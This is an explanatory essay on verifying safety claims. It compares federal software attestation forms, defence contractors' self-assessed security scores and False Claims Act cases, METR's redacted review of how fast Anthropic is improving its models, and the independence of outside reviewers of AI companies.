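In 2020, hackers used SolarWinds' software updates to get into several federal agencies. The government later told agencies to use software only from suppliers that had signed a statement about how they developed it. The common form for these statements came out on 11 March 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's web page *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* describes the form as based on federal guidance for secure development.

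The supplier first identified the software, which could be one version of one product or everything the company made. In the draft that the software company Chainguard reproduces in *CISA Secure Software Development Attestation Form (Draft)*, the supplier then attested that it "presently makes consistent use" of practices that included separating and protecting the systems used to build software, and "regularly logging, monitoring, and auditing" who and what had access to them. A supplier could attach an outside assessment instead of signing, but the form required no evidence. A supplier that looked at its access records once a year could decide that this was regular enough and sign.

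Early drafts of CISA's software attestation form required the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign. An industry coalition objected that this would burden large suppliers with many products. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self Attestation Form*, the final version let the chief executive delegate signing to any employee with authority to bind the company. This was more convenient, but it made it less likely that a senior executive would ask the engineers for proof.

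GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing, warned on its own version of the form that providing wilfully false information might be a crime (GSA, 2024). But a prosecutor would first have to learn that a statement was false, and nobody routinely checked the signed statements against suppliers' records.

President Biden tried to change this in January 2025, days before he left office. Under his order, suppliers would have submitted their attestations in machine-readable form, with supporting documents. CISA would have checked that every attestation was complete and compared a sample with the evidence. The public still wouldn't have seen any supplier's security records, but the government would have published which suppliers and software versions passed or failed, and could have referred failures to the attorney general.

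The Trump administration withdrew the plan in June 2025, before any of it was carried out. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form itself. They were proved right on 23 January 2026, when the White House budget director withdrew the common requirement (Vought, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*).

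The memorandum, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), criticizes the old policy for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". It also faults the policy for ignoring insecure hardware and preventing agencies from developing their own requirements. Each agency can now set its own, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). Agencies may still use the form, but Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that the change will create more uncertainty for suppliers.

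A supplier could have signed the form without making its software any safer. The government had planned to fix that weakness, but it cancelled the plan before anyone could see whether it worked. The common requirement lasted less than two years, so it can fairly be called unproven, as can the arrangement that replaced it.

### Defence contractors' scores

The Defense Department asked many of its contractors for a number. Those that hold sensitive but unclassified defence information have to meet 110 security requirements. Since late 2020, they have had to assess themselves and file the result in a government database:

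Score = 110 − points for unmet requirements (5, 3 or 1 each, depending on importance)

Scores range from −203, for a contractor that meets none of the requirements, to 110, for one that meets them all. A score is more informative than a signature, but a 105 could mean that a contractor missed five minor requirements or one major one.

The department's inspector general issued five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' uneven compliance with the security rules. Auditors found gaps such as weak passwords and missing multifactor authentication, and they found that department officials hadn't verified that contractors complied. Some of that work predates the scores, but it shows why a contractor's own assessment might be too generous.

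In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP filed a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the true figure was −142, 246 points lower on a scale that spans 313. MORSECORP left the 104 in the database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. A single case is weak evidence about the typical contractor.

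The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which covers knowing or reckless false claims for public money. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, and the whistleblower in the MORSECORP case received $851,000. Former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought another case, over a score of 98 that the government alleged was for a "fictitious" computing environment. Georgia Tech's research company settled for $875,000 in 2025 without a finding of liability.

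The people who keep security records can see them even when the public can't, and the Act gives those people a reason to report what they know. An AI company's employees could check its unpublished evidence in the same way. However, the Act applies only where government money is involved. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but it doesn't offer them a share of any penalty.

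The Defense Department has also begun to require outside assessment. It expects most contractors with this kind of information to need an examination by an accredited assessor every three years, in a phase scheduled to start on 10 November 2026. A senior official at the contractor also confirms every year that the company still complies. A company that scores at least 88 and has only minor gaps can pass conditionally, and then has 180 days to fix the gaps.

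Assessors can do this because they all work from the same 110 requirements, but AI safety has no such list. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. She writes that companies "are not in the business of making structured, standardized claims" that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. A reviewer who visits an AI company therefore has to decide what to measure and also check whether the company measured it correctly.

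### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the most detailed attempt so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person.

| Evidence | What METR had | What the public has |
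|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models | Anthropic's scores | A trend that includes these models |
| Staff interviews | About 15 | Selected remarks |
| Possible bottlenecks to faster progress | Internal evidence | METR's conclusion, with the analysis redacted |
| Anthropic's August risk report | The private version | The public version, and METR's comments on how they differ |
| The unreleased models themselves | No access, and METR didn't ask for it | No access |

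METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

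Public readers learn a good deal when a reviewer with access to unpublished evidence reports on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, and outsiders could have learned their scores only from METR or Anthropic. METR also suggested that the August report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as roughly two instead of less than two. Readers of the public version could not have known that one private figure implied a speed-up of 1.97.

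Readers still have to take the most important evidence on trust. METR based its overall judgement on more than the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. For example, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That may be its most important finding for policymakers, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind it. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

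METR had to trust Anthropic too. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews rather than running the unreleased models to confirm their scores. After an earlier review of an Anthropic report in 2025, METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

Three weeks before METR's results were published, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. Anthropic justified the redactions in METR's study by saying that the details could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy,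 conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Withholding this evidence may have a safety benefit. A description of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which might cause the acceleration that worries safety researchers. But Anthropic also profits from keeping its methods secret, and it was about to sell shares to the public.

Readers at least know that something is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a clear improvement on its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report. That report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether leaving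 out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

Sharing secrets with a reviewer also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it described as near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was taken in either incident. A company can reasonably want a reviewer to have good security before sharing its training records with them, but small non-profits may find that security expensive.

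### Access without a public account

The US government also sees models that the public can't, but says much less about it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

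As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't find out what officials test for or what result would make them object. A model that the government lets through may have passed a demanding examination, or nobody may have had time to look at it.

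Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed list of cyberattack tests would be useful to attackers. Bank regulators also keep their findings about individual banks confidential, but they publish the manuals their examiners follow, so depositors can learn what an examination covers without seeing the results. The government could similarly disclose which dangers it tests for, who makes the decision and how many models it has examined.

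Unlike METR, the government can evidently delay a model's release. But METR's heavily redacted report is far more useful than a government test that nobody describes to a reader who wants to know whether a company kept its promises.

### Who pays, who decides what to examine, and who publishes

| Reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor of a defence contractor | The contractor | The Defense Department | No report |
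| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free use of AI models from developers | METR, within the access Anthropic allows | METR's report, after Anthropic's redactions |
| US government, before a model's release | The government | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The most familiar test of an evaluator's independence is who pays it. Companies pay the auditors who give opinions on their financial controls, and those auditors often missed the weaknesses that later led to restatements. METR avoids this problem. It states in its description of its funding that it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free computing from AI companies. It could also lose a company's goodwill and still fund its work, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

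A reviewer's donors can have interests too. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Tallinn has also campaigned for a slowdown in AI development, so it isn't obvious whether his interests would make a reviewer more lenient or stricter.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay cites METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

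METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. For instance, the staff survey's sample was too small and its questions too poorly framed to reveal much about risk. METR later suggested that the August report could have described the acceleration more informatively. Cotra's colleagues had said in their official review that it was only plausible that Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold, but she wrote that, from her reading, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

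Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Both of those criticisms appeared because Anthropic had agreed to give METR access and let it publish. Anthropic can stop cooperating, and METR's only recourse would be to say so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. METR once took care to explain, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

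More reviewers would reduce the dependence on one organisation. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits that rule awkwardly because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is big enough not to depend on that income, but the people who run the partnership may not welcome a critical report.

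The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in 2026, includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring a friendly consultant, providing two documents and forbidding the consultant to publish. The pledge would be much easier to check if each company disclosed who paid the reviewer, which requests for evidence the company refused and whether it changed the text of the review.

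Companies would still decide what to redact. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people the company didn't choose see the full evidence. However, members of Congress leak, and few of them could interpret a training curve. A more modest step would be for the reviewer to publish whether it agreed that each redacted detail would help a competitor or an attacker. METR could do that without revealing the secrets, and a company that had redacted something merely embarrassing would have to explain why its reviewer disagreed.
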